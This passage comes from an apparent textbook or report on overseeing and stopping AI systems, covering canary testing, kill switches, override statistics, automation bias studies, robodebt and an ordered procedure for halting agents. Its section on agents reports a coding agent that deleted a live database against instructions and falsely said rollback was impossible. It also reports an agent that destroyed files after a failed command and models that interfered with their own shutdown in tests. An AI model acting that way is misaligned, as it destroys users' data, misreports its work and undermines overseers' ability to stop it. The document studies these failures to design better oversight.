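requests, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With p₁ = 0.01 and p₂ = 0.015,

n = 7.84 × 0.024675 / 0.000025 ≈ 7,700

The lender receives 50 requests a second, so a canary with 5% of traffic reaches 7,700 requests in 51 minutes, and one with 1% takes over four hours. The 5% canary can finish sooner if the lender compares it with the other 95% of traffic. This larger comparison group gives a more certain estimate of the old version's error rate, so the canary needs only about 4,800 requests, which take 32 minutes. In that time the new version causes about 24 extra errors.

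Smaller differences take much longer to find. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.25% requires about 28,000 requests in each group. A test with 80% power misses one in five rises of the size it was designed to detect. Raising the power to 90% increases the requirement from 7,700 requests per group to about 10,400.

These figures are correct only if engineers look at the result once, at the end, and if errors are independent. If engineers check ten times and stop at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. That may be acceptable, since a false alarm only delays a good release. If errors are not independent, the canary needs more requests. For example, when one customer's faulty record makes ten attempts fail, those ten errors provide little more information than one.

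An average can hide a fault that affects only one group. If 2% of applications come from Swiss customers, a 5% canary takes about 27 hours to collect 4,800 Swiss applications.

Rare faults need a different calculation. If a fault occurs in a share p of requests, the chance that it never appears in n requests is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that expression must fall to 0.05, which gives

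n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

A test needs about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including a fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests. The lender's 5% canary takes 33 hours to reach that number, while shadow running on all traffic takes 100 minutes. After a full release, the same fault would occur about 43 times a day. Even if the fault appears during the test, somebody has to recognise it among 300,000 outputs.

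A larger sample doesn't help if an error takes months to show. Within the hour, a canary can reveal crashes, slow answers and a jump in approvals, but not whether the newly approved customers will repay. A lender that wants evidence of repayment before a full release has to keep the canary small for months, or else release the model based on indirect signs. A small canary also doesn't test whether the new version can handle all the traffic at once.

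### Flags, rate limits and fallbacks

A feature flag lets staff change how software behaves while it is running, without releasing new code. The lender might have one flag for the whole model and others for particular uses, such as loans above €1,000. If the model starts approving people who can't repay, turning off the flag for large loans prevents the most expensive mistakes and leaves most shoppers unaffected.

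A change to a flag takes effect on each server when that server next reads the flag. A server that can't reach the stored flags will use either the last value it read or a default in its code. Engineers should choose this default carefully, because if it is "on", a storage failure could switch a disabled model back on. They should also delete flags they no longer need, since ten on-off flags allow 1,024 combinations, more than most teams will test. Knight Capital's losses began with an old flag that engineers had reused.

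A rate limit caps the number of requests the model answers in a given period. In a common design, the gateway gives each caller credits at a steady rate r, up to a maximum of b. Each request uses one credit, and the gateway refuses requests from a caller who has none left. A caller can therefore get at most b + r × t answers in t seconds. With two credits a second and a maximum of 100, a shop can get at most 7,300 answers in an hour, however badly its software malfunctions.

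Rate limits work well when one caller is causing the trouble, such as a fraudster testing thousands of invented applicants to learn what the model approves, though the fraudster can get round a limit on each caller by opening more accounts. They work less well when the model itself is at fault. If the lender cut its model from 50 requests a second to ten, it would make 80% fewer loans, both harmful and good.

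Diverting requests to a fallback keeps some service going. An engineer can change the route by hand or install a circuit breaker, software that diverts requests automatically when the model's error rate passes a threshold. After a set time, the breaker lets a few requests through to the model. It restores the normal route if they succeed and otherwise waits again. A breaker can react only to errors it can measure, such as timeouts and invalid scores. It wouldn't have detected the lender's income fault, because every score was a valid number.

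The fallback also has to cope with the volume of applications, which for the lender is 180,000 an hour. If a loan officer takes six minutes over each application, diverting 1% of them to people would occupy 180 officers. To divert more than that, the lender needs a fixed rule, such as approving returning customers for up to €100 and asking everyone else to pay by card. The rule will turn away many people who would have repaid, but it can be applied as fast as applications arrive.

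### Revoking keys and disabling the endpoint

A program that calls a model usually identifies itself with a secret key. If one shop's software is sending forged applications, the lender can revoke that shop's key without affecting the others. Some systems exchange the key for a temporary pass, which might last an hour. Revoking the key then stops new passes but may leave the existing one valid until it expires, so engineers need a way to cancel passes too. Restoring access takes longer than revoking it, because the shop has to install a new key. If 200 shops share one key through a payment company, the lender can't revoke one shop's access without cutting off all 200.

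Disabling the endpoint cuts off every caller. The least disruptive way is to refuse new requests, let those in progress finish and keep the model loaded, so that staff can restore service within seconds. Shutting down the servers saves money, but the model must be reloaded later, and a company that rents scarce chips may not get them back. Neither method stops an agent that is partway through a task outside the endpoint; that requires the controls for stopping a running system.

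### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US export-control directive to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. This applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer the same day, although, as the CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out, the directive did not order a general shutdown.

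Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says only that the company did this "to ensure compliance". VPNCentral's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5* attributes the decision to Anthropic's inability to separate the two groups of users reliably. VPNCentral is a less authoritative source, but its explanation fits what a provider normally knows about its users. An e-mail address or a payment card doesn't establish nationality. An internet address suggests which country a person is in, but the directive covered foreigners living in the United States and not Americans abroad. Many requests also come through other companies' software, and the provider may see only the company's key.

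An operator can block some requests and allow others only if its system can tell them apart. Anthropic could tell requests for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from requests for its other models, so customers kept access to the others. It had no reliable way to tell foreign nationals from Americans, so it could comply only by cutting off both groups. An imperfect filter would not have been enough. Anthropic describes the withdrawal as recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and if 100 million of them were foreign nationals, a filter that recognised 99% of those would have let a million through.

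Anthropic complied but objected that the response was out of proportion. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, which Anthropic understood to be a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in restoring the models.

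The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). The withdrawal had lasted 19 days. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* describes a gradual return across platforms with a new classifier, a second model that blocks attempts to exploit the first. The classifier sorts requests by their content, which the system can examine, so it works without identifying the user. It will still block some legitimate security work and miss some attacks.

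*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls to determine users' nationality. Such controls would have allowed a narrower withdrawal, but people would have to prove their nationality before using a chatbot, and the provider would have to protect their documents or find a way to check them without keeping them.

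The lender faces the same problem when its supplier sends annual incomes in the monthly field. Suppose the supplier provides incomes for 5% of applications, each harmful loan costs the lender €400, and each application diverted to the fixed rule costs it €1.50 in lost profit. In the table, the rule is assumed to prevent all the harmful loans.

| Per hour | Divert every application | Divert only the supplier's |
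|---|---|---|
| Applications diverted | 180,000 | 9,000 |
| Harmful loans prevented | 360 | 360 |
| Losses avoided | €144,000 | €144,000 |
| Profit lost | €270,000 | €13,500 |

Diverting every application costs the lender more than the fault does, but diverting only the supplier's applications saves it €130,500 an hour. Selective diversion works only if each live request carries the supplier's name and the router can read it, so engineers have to add that label before the fault occurs. The calculation counts only the lender's money. Adding €400 for the harm to each person who gets a loan they can't repay would bring the total loss avoided to €288,000, and even diverting every application would be worthwhile.

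### What a shutdown breaks and what it leaves running

Other software may depend on the disabled model in ways its owners have forgotten. The lender's fraud team might feed the default probability into its own model. When the loan model's endpoint stops responding, the fraud software may fail, or it may replace the missing value with zero and treat every applicant as certain to repay. A list of programs with keys to the endpoint helps find such dependencies, but it won't include a program that reads the scores from a shared database.

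Programs that get an error often try again immediately. If each failed request leads to three more attempts, the lender's 50 requests a second become 200, which may overload the gateway or the fallback. Engineers can make programs wait longer after each failure and vary the wait slightly at random, so that they don't all retry at the same time. Engineers should also restore service in steps, since waiting programs may all send their requests as soon as the endpoint reopens.

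A fallback that nobody has used for a year may not work. The checkout software may have stopped sending a field that the fixed rule needs, or the loan officers who knew the old procedure may have left. The lender can find such faults early by sending a small share of ordinary traffic to the fallback every day. This doesn't show whether the fallback can handle the full load, so the lender also needs to run a load test with simulated or shadowed requests.

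Old outputs can remain in use after the model has stopped. To give returning shoppers a consistent answer, the lender might store each score for 24 hours. The checkout would then keep approving loans from stored scores for up to a day after the shutdown, unless someone deletes them. Deleting all of them sends every returning shopper to the fallback, so it helps to store the model's version with each score and delete only those from the faulty version. Queued work can also continue after the shutdown. An overnight program may already hold a list of customers whose credit limits it will raise based on that afternoon's scores, and it can finish without the endpoint.

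Finally, the model may also run outside the endpoint. A shop may have a copy on its tills for use when the internet connection fails, or an analyst may run one to prepare monthly reports. The lender's engineers have to disable separately each copy they can reach. For tills that may be disconnected, they can build in an expiry date in advance, after which the software stops scoring applicants until it has contacted the lender. A seven-day expiry limits how long a disconnected copy can keep approving bad loans, but it also disables a sound model in any shop that loses its connection for more than a week.

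## Disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs

Disabling a model is too drastic when only one output looks wrong. A loan officer who doubts a single score can leave the model running and deal with that applicant herself. Her remaining options depend on how far the decision has gone.

Before the model scores an applicant, the overseer can decide not to use it for that case. For example, if the applicant earns seasonal wages in two countries and the model learned only from people with one salary, she can send the application straight to manual review. Once she has seen a score, she can disregard it and decide from the payslips and bank statements alone, though she may reach the same decision as the model. She can also override the score, for example by refusing a loan that the model would have approved. After the lender has paid the shop, she can only try to reverse the decision.

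| Operation | What the overseer must know | Time available | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not using the system | Which cases the system handles badly, and that this is one of them | Until the model receives the case | The reason, and who decides instead |
| Disregarding an output | Why the output is unreliable, and how to decide without it | Until the decision takes effect | The unused output, the reason and the evidence used instead |
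| Overriding an output | What the right decision is | Until the decision takes effect | Both decisions, the reason, the model's version and, later, the true outcome |
| Reversing a decision | What the decision has already caused, and what staff can still undo | Until the effects become permanent or a legal deadline passes | The original decision, the correction, whom staff told and what harm remains |

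Disregarding an output is harder than it sounds, because people are influenced by a number once they have seen it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate in front of them. The AI's figure influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did. Researchers often measure this influence as the weight of advice,

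w = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final answer. If the loan officer would have put an applicant's risk of default at 20%, sees the model's 6% and settles on 13%, then w = (13 − 20) / (6 − 20) = 0.5. Giving good advice half the weight is sensible. But if she knows that the 6% came from a forged payslip, w should be zero. She has a better chance of achieving that if she makes her own estimate before she looks at the score.

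### From one override to a suspended system

A good log lets other people act on what one overseer has noticed. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work in a hospital where an AI tool marks possible bleeding on head CT scans. The radiologist who reads a scan provides real-time oversight and can ignore or override the tool's finding. Senior radiologists and safety staff provide systemic oversight by looking for patterns across many scans, and they can restrict or suspend the tool. Regulators and compliance officers can require retraining or withdraw the tool's approval.

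Suppose the tool starts to mistake harmless calcium deposits for bleeding after the hospital buys a new scanner. A radiologist notices the mistake, corrects the tool's draft report and records why. Seven colleagues do the same in other cases that month. Each has seen only one mistake, but the clinical safety officer who reviews the log finds that all eight scans came from the new scanner. The hospital's radiology governance committee can then limit the tool to certain groups of patients. If that isn't enough, the clinical lead suspends it for the affected diagnoses, informs the digital health team and reports the fault to the vendor.

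The hospital will miss the pattern if radiologists correct reports without giving a reason, or if the monthly figures combine all the scanners. When two people share oversight, there is also a risk that neither takes responsibility. Gaube and colleagues found this risk when they applied their framework to hiring, in an arrangement with two official overseers. They applied the framework to four fields to see whether it was practical and useful, but did not measure whether it reduces harm.

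### When overriding helps

An override can also replace a correct output with a wrong one. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, s the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches and corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. Out of N outputs, she corrects N × e × s and spoils N × (1 − e) × f. Overriding therefore reduces the number of errors only if

e × s > (1 − e) × f

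Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and 1% are wrong. An overseer who catches 60% of the errors corrects 60 outputs. If she also wrongly overrides 5% of the 9,900 correct outputs, she introduces 495 new errors, and the total rises from 100 to 535. To reduce the total, she must wrongly override fewer than 60 of the correct outputs, or about 0.6%. For yes-or-no decisions, this means more than half of her overrides must be right.

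The table shows the same overseer working with three different models.

| Share of outputs wrong | Errors before | Corrected | Spoiled | Errors after | Highest acceptable f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 450 | 850 | 6.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 60 | 495 | 535 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 500 | 504 | 0.06% |

She improves the results of a poor model but worsens those of a good one, and a good model can become poor overnight. When the lender's supplier sends annual incomes in the monthly field, 4% of the decisions on its applicants are harmful, and the limit on f for those applicants rises to 2.5%. An organisation that measures its overseers only when the model is working well may conclude that they are useless and remove them before a failure like this one.

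Overseers can do better by reviewing only the outputs most likely to be wrong. If half of the 100 errors are among the 500 outputs with the lowest model confidence, an overseer who reviews only those 500 corrects 30 and spoils about 23. The limit on f also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Missing a bleed in the brain usually does far more harm than an unnecessary second look. If each correction prevents ten times as much harm as each spoiled output causes, the limit on f in the 1% example rises to 6%, and 5% becomes acceptable.

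The assumed rates of 60% and 5% are close to those in one experiment with doctors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either another radiologist or an AI had already marked. They corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings (48%) and made 68 of 1,314 correct ones wrong (5.2%). The review corrected more errors than it introduced because a quarter of the first readings were wrong. If only 1% had been wrong, the same rates would have meant about 48 corrections and 512 new errors in 10,000 readings. The radiologists might behave differently in ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer.

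### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output, lowers s. In the pathology experiment, wrong advice from the AI overturned a correct first estimate about 7% of the time. Under time pressure this was no more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger. The AI still improved the experts' performance overall.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which the effect was far stronger. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. These figures suggest that experience gives only partial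 protection against wrong ratings. They don't predict error rates in practice, because the researchers had invented the ratings and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases.

Software design also affects how often people correct an AI's outputs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort. Logging can therefore discourage overrides if the software requires a written reason for every override but none for an acceptance. The lender could also ask for a short reason in a random sample of acceptances.

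People can also trust a system too little (algorithm aversion), which raises f. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians rejected 104 AI recommendations that differed from their own first diagnosis, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those cases. Some of the other 71 recommendations may have been wrong too, but the clinicians would probably have done better to accept all 104. Radiologists did much better in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025), a study of patients with a brittle-bone disease. When at least five of the seven disagreed with the AI, they were right in 76 of 86 cases. A majority of specialists is likely to be more reliable than one doctor, but few organisations can afford seven overseers for each output.

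*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) found little difference in accuracy between an AI tool and the radiologists who could consult it in routine care. The tool alone was right in 1,075 of 1,143 cases and the radiologists in 1,067. They disagreed in 144 cases. The totals imply that the radiologists were right in 68 of these and the tool in 76, but also that they were never both wrong about the same case. That is surprising, so this split may be unreliable. Using the tool was optional, so some disagreements may have come from radiologists who never looked at its output.

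Training may help overseers decide when to trust a system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 US Army cadets at West Point to identify military targets, then gave them advice and let them change their answers. The cadets showed less automation bias than members of the public of similar age and education. They had volunteered for the study and differed from the public in more than their training, so the comparison can't show that training caused the difference.

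Telling overseers where an opinion comes from may also make them more alert. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists corrected more errors when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a colleague. Automation bias isn't inevitable in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who didn't, and found no sign that the doctors had simply adopted its assessments. However, the comparison doesn't show how the doctors would have responded if the chatbot had made a serious error.

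### Overseeing a discriminatory system

Regulators often want human overseers to prevent discrimination as well as factual errors. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers asked 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a loan or a job. One group decided alone. Another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

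Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. Participants also overrode advice to suit their own preferences, and the fair AI did not reduce bias about nationality. Although the biased advice changed whom participants chose, Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, because participants often rejected advice that would have earned them more money.

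In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance, monitoring outcomes, and giving decision-makers feedback on their own performance and possible biases. The break-even condition can't replace this monitoring, because an overseer might reduce total errors while correcting them mainly for people like herself.

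Measuring fairness requires agreement on what a fair outcome is. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that an overseer and the system's provider may reasonably disagree about this, which makes it hard to prove that automation bias distorted a decision. The lender has an additional problem with ordinary errors. If an officer overrides an approval and refuses the loan, nobody will ever learn whether the applicant would have repaid, so the lender can't fully measure f. (Using such overrides as training data creates problems of its own.)

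### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. In experiments where the AI alone did better than people alone, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI. Where people alone did better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than the people.

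In one set of experiments, people alone were right 55% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

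These experiments are old by AI standards. Models have since overtaken people at many more tasks, so overriding them probably now does harm on more tasks too. More than 95% of the systems in the analysis left the final decision to a person, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving the person and the system the parts of a task that each does better. Only three of the experiments tried this, and their average gain was not statistically significant.

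### Green's objection

Ben Green, of the University of Michigan, thinks that laws should stop relying on people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't perform the oversight they require. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a government can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who can override it, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. The promise of oversight thus makes it easier for governments to adopt systems they shouldn't use at all.

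Green would require agencies to justify an algorithm before adopting it, by showing that it suits the decision and giving evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject the plan. His proposal matters beyond government because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to disregard or override outputs, according to the summary in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026).

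Researchers who design oversight accept much of this criticism. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm, and they cite Green on the illusion of control this creates. They propose specifying the information, skills, time and authority each overseer needs, and adding people who can change the whole system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise calls oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

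*Better together* gives three reasons to keep people involved: they can correct errors and bias, they can be held accountable while software can't, and they can respond with empathy to someone's circumstances. Green's objection is strongest against the accountability argument, since it is unfair to hold an official responsible for errors she had no realistic chance of catching. It is weaker against the argument from individual circumstances, since a loan officer may have information that the model doesn't, such as that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave.

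The experiments support Green's view that nobody should assume oversight works, but they don't show that it always fails. The radiologists who reviewed mammograms removed 145 more errors than they introduced. Without evidence that oversight works, Green would not let the agency use the algorithm, whereas Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen where effective oversight isn't possible. For decisions about benefits, bail or credit, Green's position seems safer, because the people affected are the ones harmed if oversight fails.

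### Ways to reverse a decision

Some decisions are easy to undo. If a model lowers a customer's credit limit and the lender has stored the old limit, an officer can restore it in seconds, but this doesn't reverse the effects of the lower limit, such as a purchase the customer had to cancel.

A delay before the decision takes effect avoids this problem. An e-mail program can hold each message for 30 seconds, and a database can mark records as deleted but keep them for 30 days. The delay helps only if somebody is likely to notice a mistake in that time. Thirty seconds is enough to spot a wrong address but not a wrong credit decision.

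When staff can't undo an action, they may be able to compensate for it. A lender that has approved a loan someone can't afford can waive the interest, extend the repayment period and correct the credit record. These new actions reduce the harm, but they need their own planning. For example, the lender has to send the correction to every credit bureau that received the original entry.

Appeals let people affected by an output start its reversal, but many don't know that the software made a mistake, or lack the time or documents to prove it. If 10% of wrongly refused loan applicants appeal and 80% of those succeed, appeals correct only 8% of the wrongful refusals. People who benefit from an error have no reason to appeal. When an appeal reveals a fault, staff should therefore search the log for everyone else the same fault affected.

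### Robodebt

Australia's government did not do this with robodebt, an automated scheme it used between 2015 and 2019 to demand repayment of welfare benefits. The scheme did not use machine learning. Its software divided a person's annual income from tax records by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the average with the income the person had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits.

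Suppose someone was on unemployment benefits for half a year, correctly reported no income, and then earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. Their average over the year was A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software counted A$1,000 of undeclared income for every fortnight of unemployment. The government then expected them to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old.

From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that such averages couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't challenge these rulings in court or apply them to other people. Each successful appeal cancelled one person's debt while the scheme kept producing new ones. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It announced A$721 million in refunds in 2020 and agreed to a further A$475 million in compensation in 2025.

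A royal commission into the scheme, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. The government could return money but could not reverse those deaths or restore the years people had spent fighting debts they did not owe.

### Agents that destroy data

An AI agent can cause permanent damage within seconds because it acts directly on files, accounts and servers. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a mistake that would only be text in a conversation can become a deleted file, a leaked secret or an unintended transfer when an agent makes it. The paper adds that two ways of acting may look equally capable but differ in how much damage they can do and how easily someone can reverse it. A click that confirms a deletion can be dangerous, and one typed command can affect thousands of files.

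In July 2025, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move some files into a new folder. According to his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. When Windows moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist, it can rename the file to the name intended for the folder. Each file therefore overwrote the one before it until only the last was left, and stopping the agent at that point would not have recovered the others.

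That same month, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing without permission. The agent wrongly told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit had kept an earlier copy that the agent had not destroyed, whereas Gupta's overwritten files had no such copy. Lemkin's experience is also a reason not to rely on an agent's account of whether an action can be reversed.

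Before giving an agent access, an organisation can sort the agent's actions by whether they can be reversed. The agent can read files freely. It can edit them if the software saves the old version somewhere the agent can't reach, and delete them if the deletion takes effect only after a delay. But if it publishes a password, the owner can change the password but can't take back anything a stranger has already copied. A person should approve such actions in advance. To keep that person attentive, the agent should ask only about actions that no backup or delay can make reversible.

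## Stopping a running system

Requiring approval for dangerous actions works only for actions that somebody anticipated. When an agent does something harmful that nobody anticipated, the overseer has to stop it while it is running.

Suppose the lender uses an agent to collect overdue instalments. The agent reads customers' accounts, emails customers, arranges bank debits and starts smaller agents, called sub-agents, to handle individual customers. It begins to chase people who have already paid, and an employee who sees their complaints presses the stop button.

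### What a stop button does

When an overseer clicks the stop button, the software that controls the agent first checks whether she has the authority to stop it. Without this check, an outsider could take the agent over. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. But a strict check can also block the person who most needs the button. If an agent lets a connected oven overheat and the only person at home is a child with no account, the child can't stop it. Equipment that can injure people nearby therefore needs a button that anyone can press, even if some people misuse it.

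The software then halts the agent, either by interrupting its current action or by letting that action finish. The halt should leave the system in a safe state. For the collection agent, this means no debit is half processed, no message is waiting to go out, and staff have a record of what the agent did.

Restarting should be a separate decision. On a machine, releasing the emergency stop only permits a restart and must not cause one. The lender's staff should first find the fault and clear the agent's task list, because otherwise it will go back to chasing the same customers. (Lawmakers have postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include the stop button, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).)

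### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The table adds rough equivalents for software, which the standard doesn't cover.

| Category | Machine | Software service | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Kill the process; requests in progress fail | Kill every process; the current action may stay half done |
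| 1 | Stop under control, then cut the power | Refuse new requests, finish or cancel current ones, then exit | Finish or undo the current action, save the log, then exit and lose all access |
| 2 | Stop under control and keep the power on | Refuse new requests but keep the model loaded | Pause with memory, task list and access intact |

An emergency stop on a machine must be category 0 or 1, both of which end with the power off. Pausing an agent resembles a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on. The paused agent keeps its credentials, so a software bug or an intruder could restart it. A pause is useful for a short interruption but unsuitable if staff suspect that someone has hijacked the agent.

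A controlled stop relies on the software to close itself down, which a frozen program can't do, so server software often sets a time limit. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers, signals a program to shut down, waits 30 seconds by default, and then kills it if it is still running. The limit has to suit the work. If a bank debit takes 45 seconds, a 30-second limit will cut off many debits midway.

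### When "off" is dangerous

Cutting the power to an automated car on a motorway could leave it stationary in a traffic lane. Driving to the hard shoulder is safer, so the car needs enough working sensors, steering and braking to get there after a fault.

Stopping software abruptly can leave a change half finished. Suppose the collection agent takes a €300 instalment from a customer's bank account and then marks it as paid in the lender's database. If someone kills the agent between these two steps, the customer has paid but still appears overdue, and the agent may collect the money again after a restart.

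A transaction would prevent this if both records were in one database, because the database makes either all the changes in a transaction or none, and discards an unfinished transaction when it restarts. But the bank and the lender have separate databases. The agent can instead record a unique number before each debit and send it to the bank with the debit, and the bank refuses any second debit with the same number. After a stop, staff can look up the debits not recorded as finished and ask the bank which ones went through.

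A safe state also has to last. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. As *The Law of Stop* recounts, he applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

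Software can leave a safe state in a similar way. Many servers run a supervisor program that restarts any process that stops. This helps after a crash, but it reverses a deliberate stop unless someone switches the supervisor off first.

### From the escalator to the AI agent

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez distinguishes four paradigms of stopping. The simplest is the escalator, where the danger is visible, anyone can press the stop button, and stopping is generally safe. People may still not press it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston and his clothing tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, somebody stopped it within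 about two minutes, though one case can't show that the campaign was the reason.

The order of steps also matters when shutting down a process plant. A chemical reactor may hold material at high pressure and temperature, and an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. Plants therefore rely on trained operators, written procedures and automatic systems that shut valves when a reading crosses a threshold. Operators also have to interpret alarms correctly. At DuPont's La Porte plant in 2014, staff attributed several alarms to a familiar problem with condensate, and a toxic gas release killed four workers.

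Stopping a train also requires coordination, because a stopped train may be hit by the one behind it. Under London's Metropolitan Railway rules of 1898, the guard of a stopped train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rails. A driver who set one off had to stop, and had to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

Software should confirm that it has received a stop command, and then confirm separately that the system has stopped. The first confirmation matters on modern trains too, where a passenger alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform. This works only if passengers know that someone has received the alarm. At London's Holland Park station in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled train pulled the alarm and saw little or no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto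 the track.

AI agents can be difficult to stop because the danger may be hard to see, the order of the shutdown steps matters, and several organisations may each control part of the system. An agent might also work around attempts to stop it. In tests, some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown, though Perez cautions that the experiments don't show how common this is.

### The order for halting an agent

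Perez identifies six places where someone can halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Halting the agent at one of these places can leave work running elsewhere. For example, disabling the model's endpoint prevents new decisions but doesn't cancel instructions the agent has already sent to other software.

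None of the laws and standards that Perez surveyed specifies an order for these steps. The following order would suit the lender's collection agent.

| Step | What staff halt | What continues if they miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All outgoing actions, at the gateway between the agent and its tools | E-mails and debits, while staff carry out the other steps |
| 2 | Scheduled jobs and automatic restarts | Tonight's job starts the agent again |
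| 3 | The main agent | It starts new sub-agents to replace those that staff stop |
| 4 | The sub-agents | Each works through the instructions it already has |
| 5 | Credentials, including temporary passes and copies held by sub-agents | Any agent that staff overlooked keeps its access |
| 6 | Work queued in other systems | The bank collects tomorrow's debits |
| 7 | The servers, once staff have copied the logs | Forgotten processes keep running |

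Staff should block the gateway first because this prevents new harm within seconds and preserves the evidence. They should block every tool, since an agent that loses one may try another. If the agent can also reach the bank without going through the gateway, they should revoke its bank credentials immediately. They also can't wait until step 6 to deal with a debit that the bank will process in five minutes. Cutting the power first can corrupt the logs and doesn't affect debits already at the bank.

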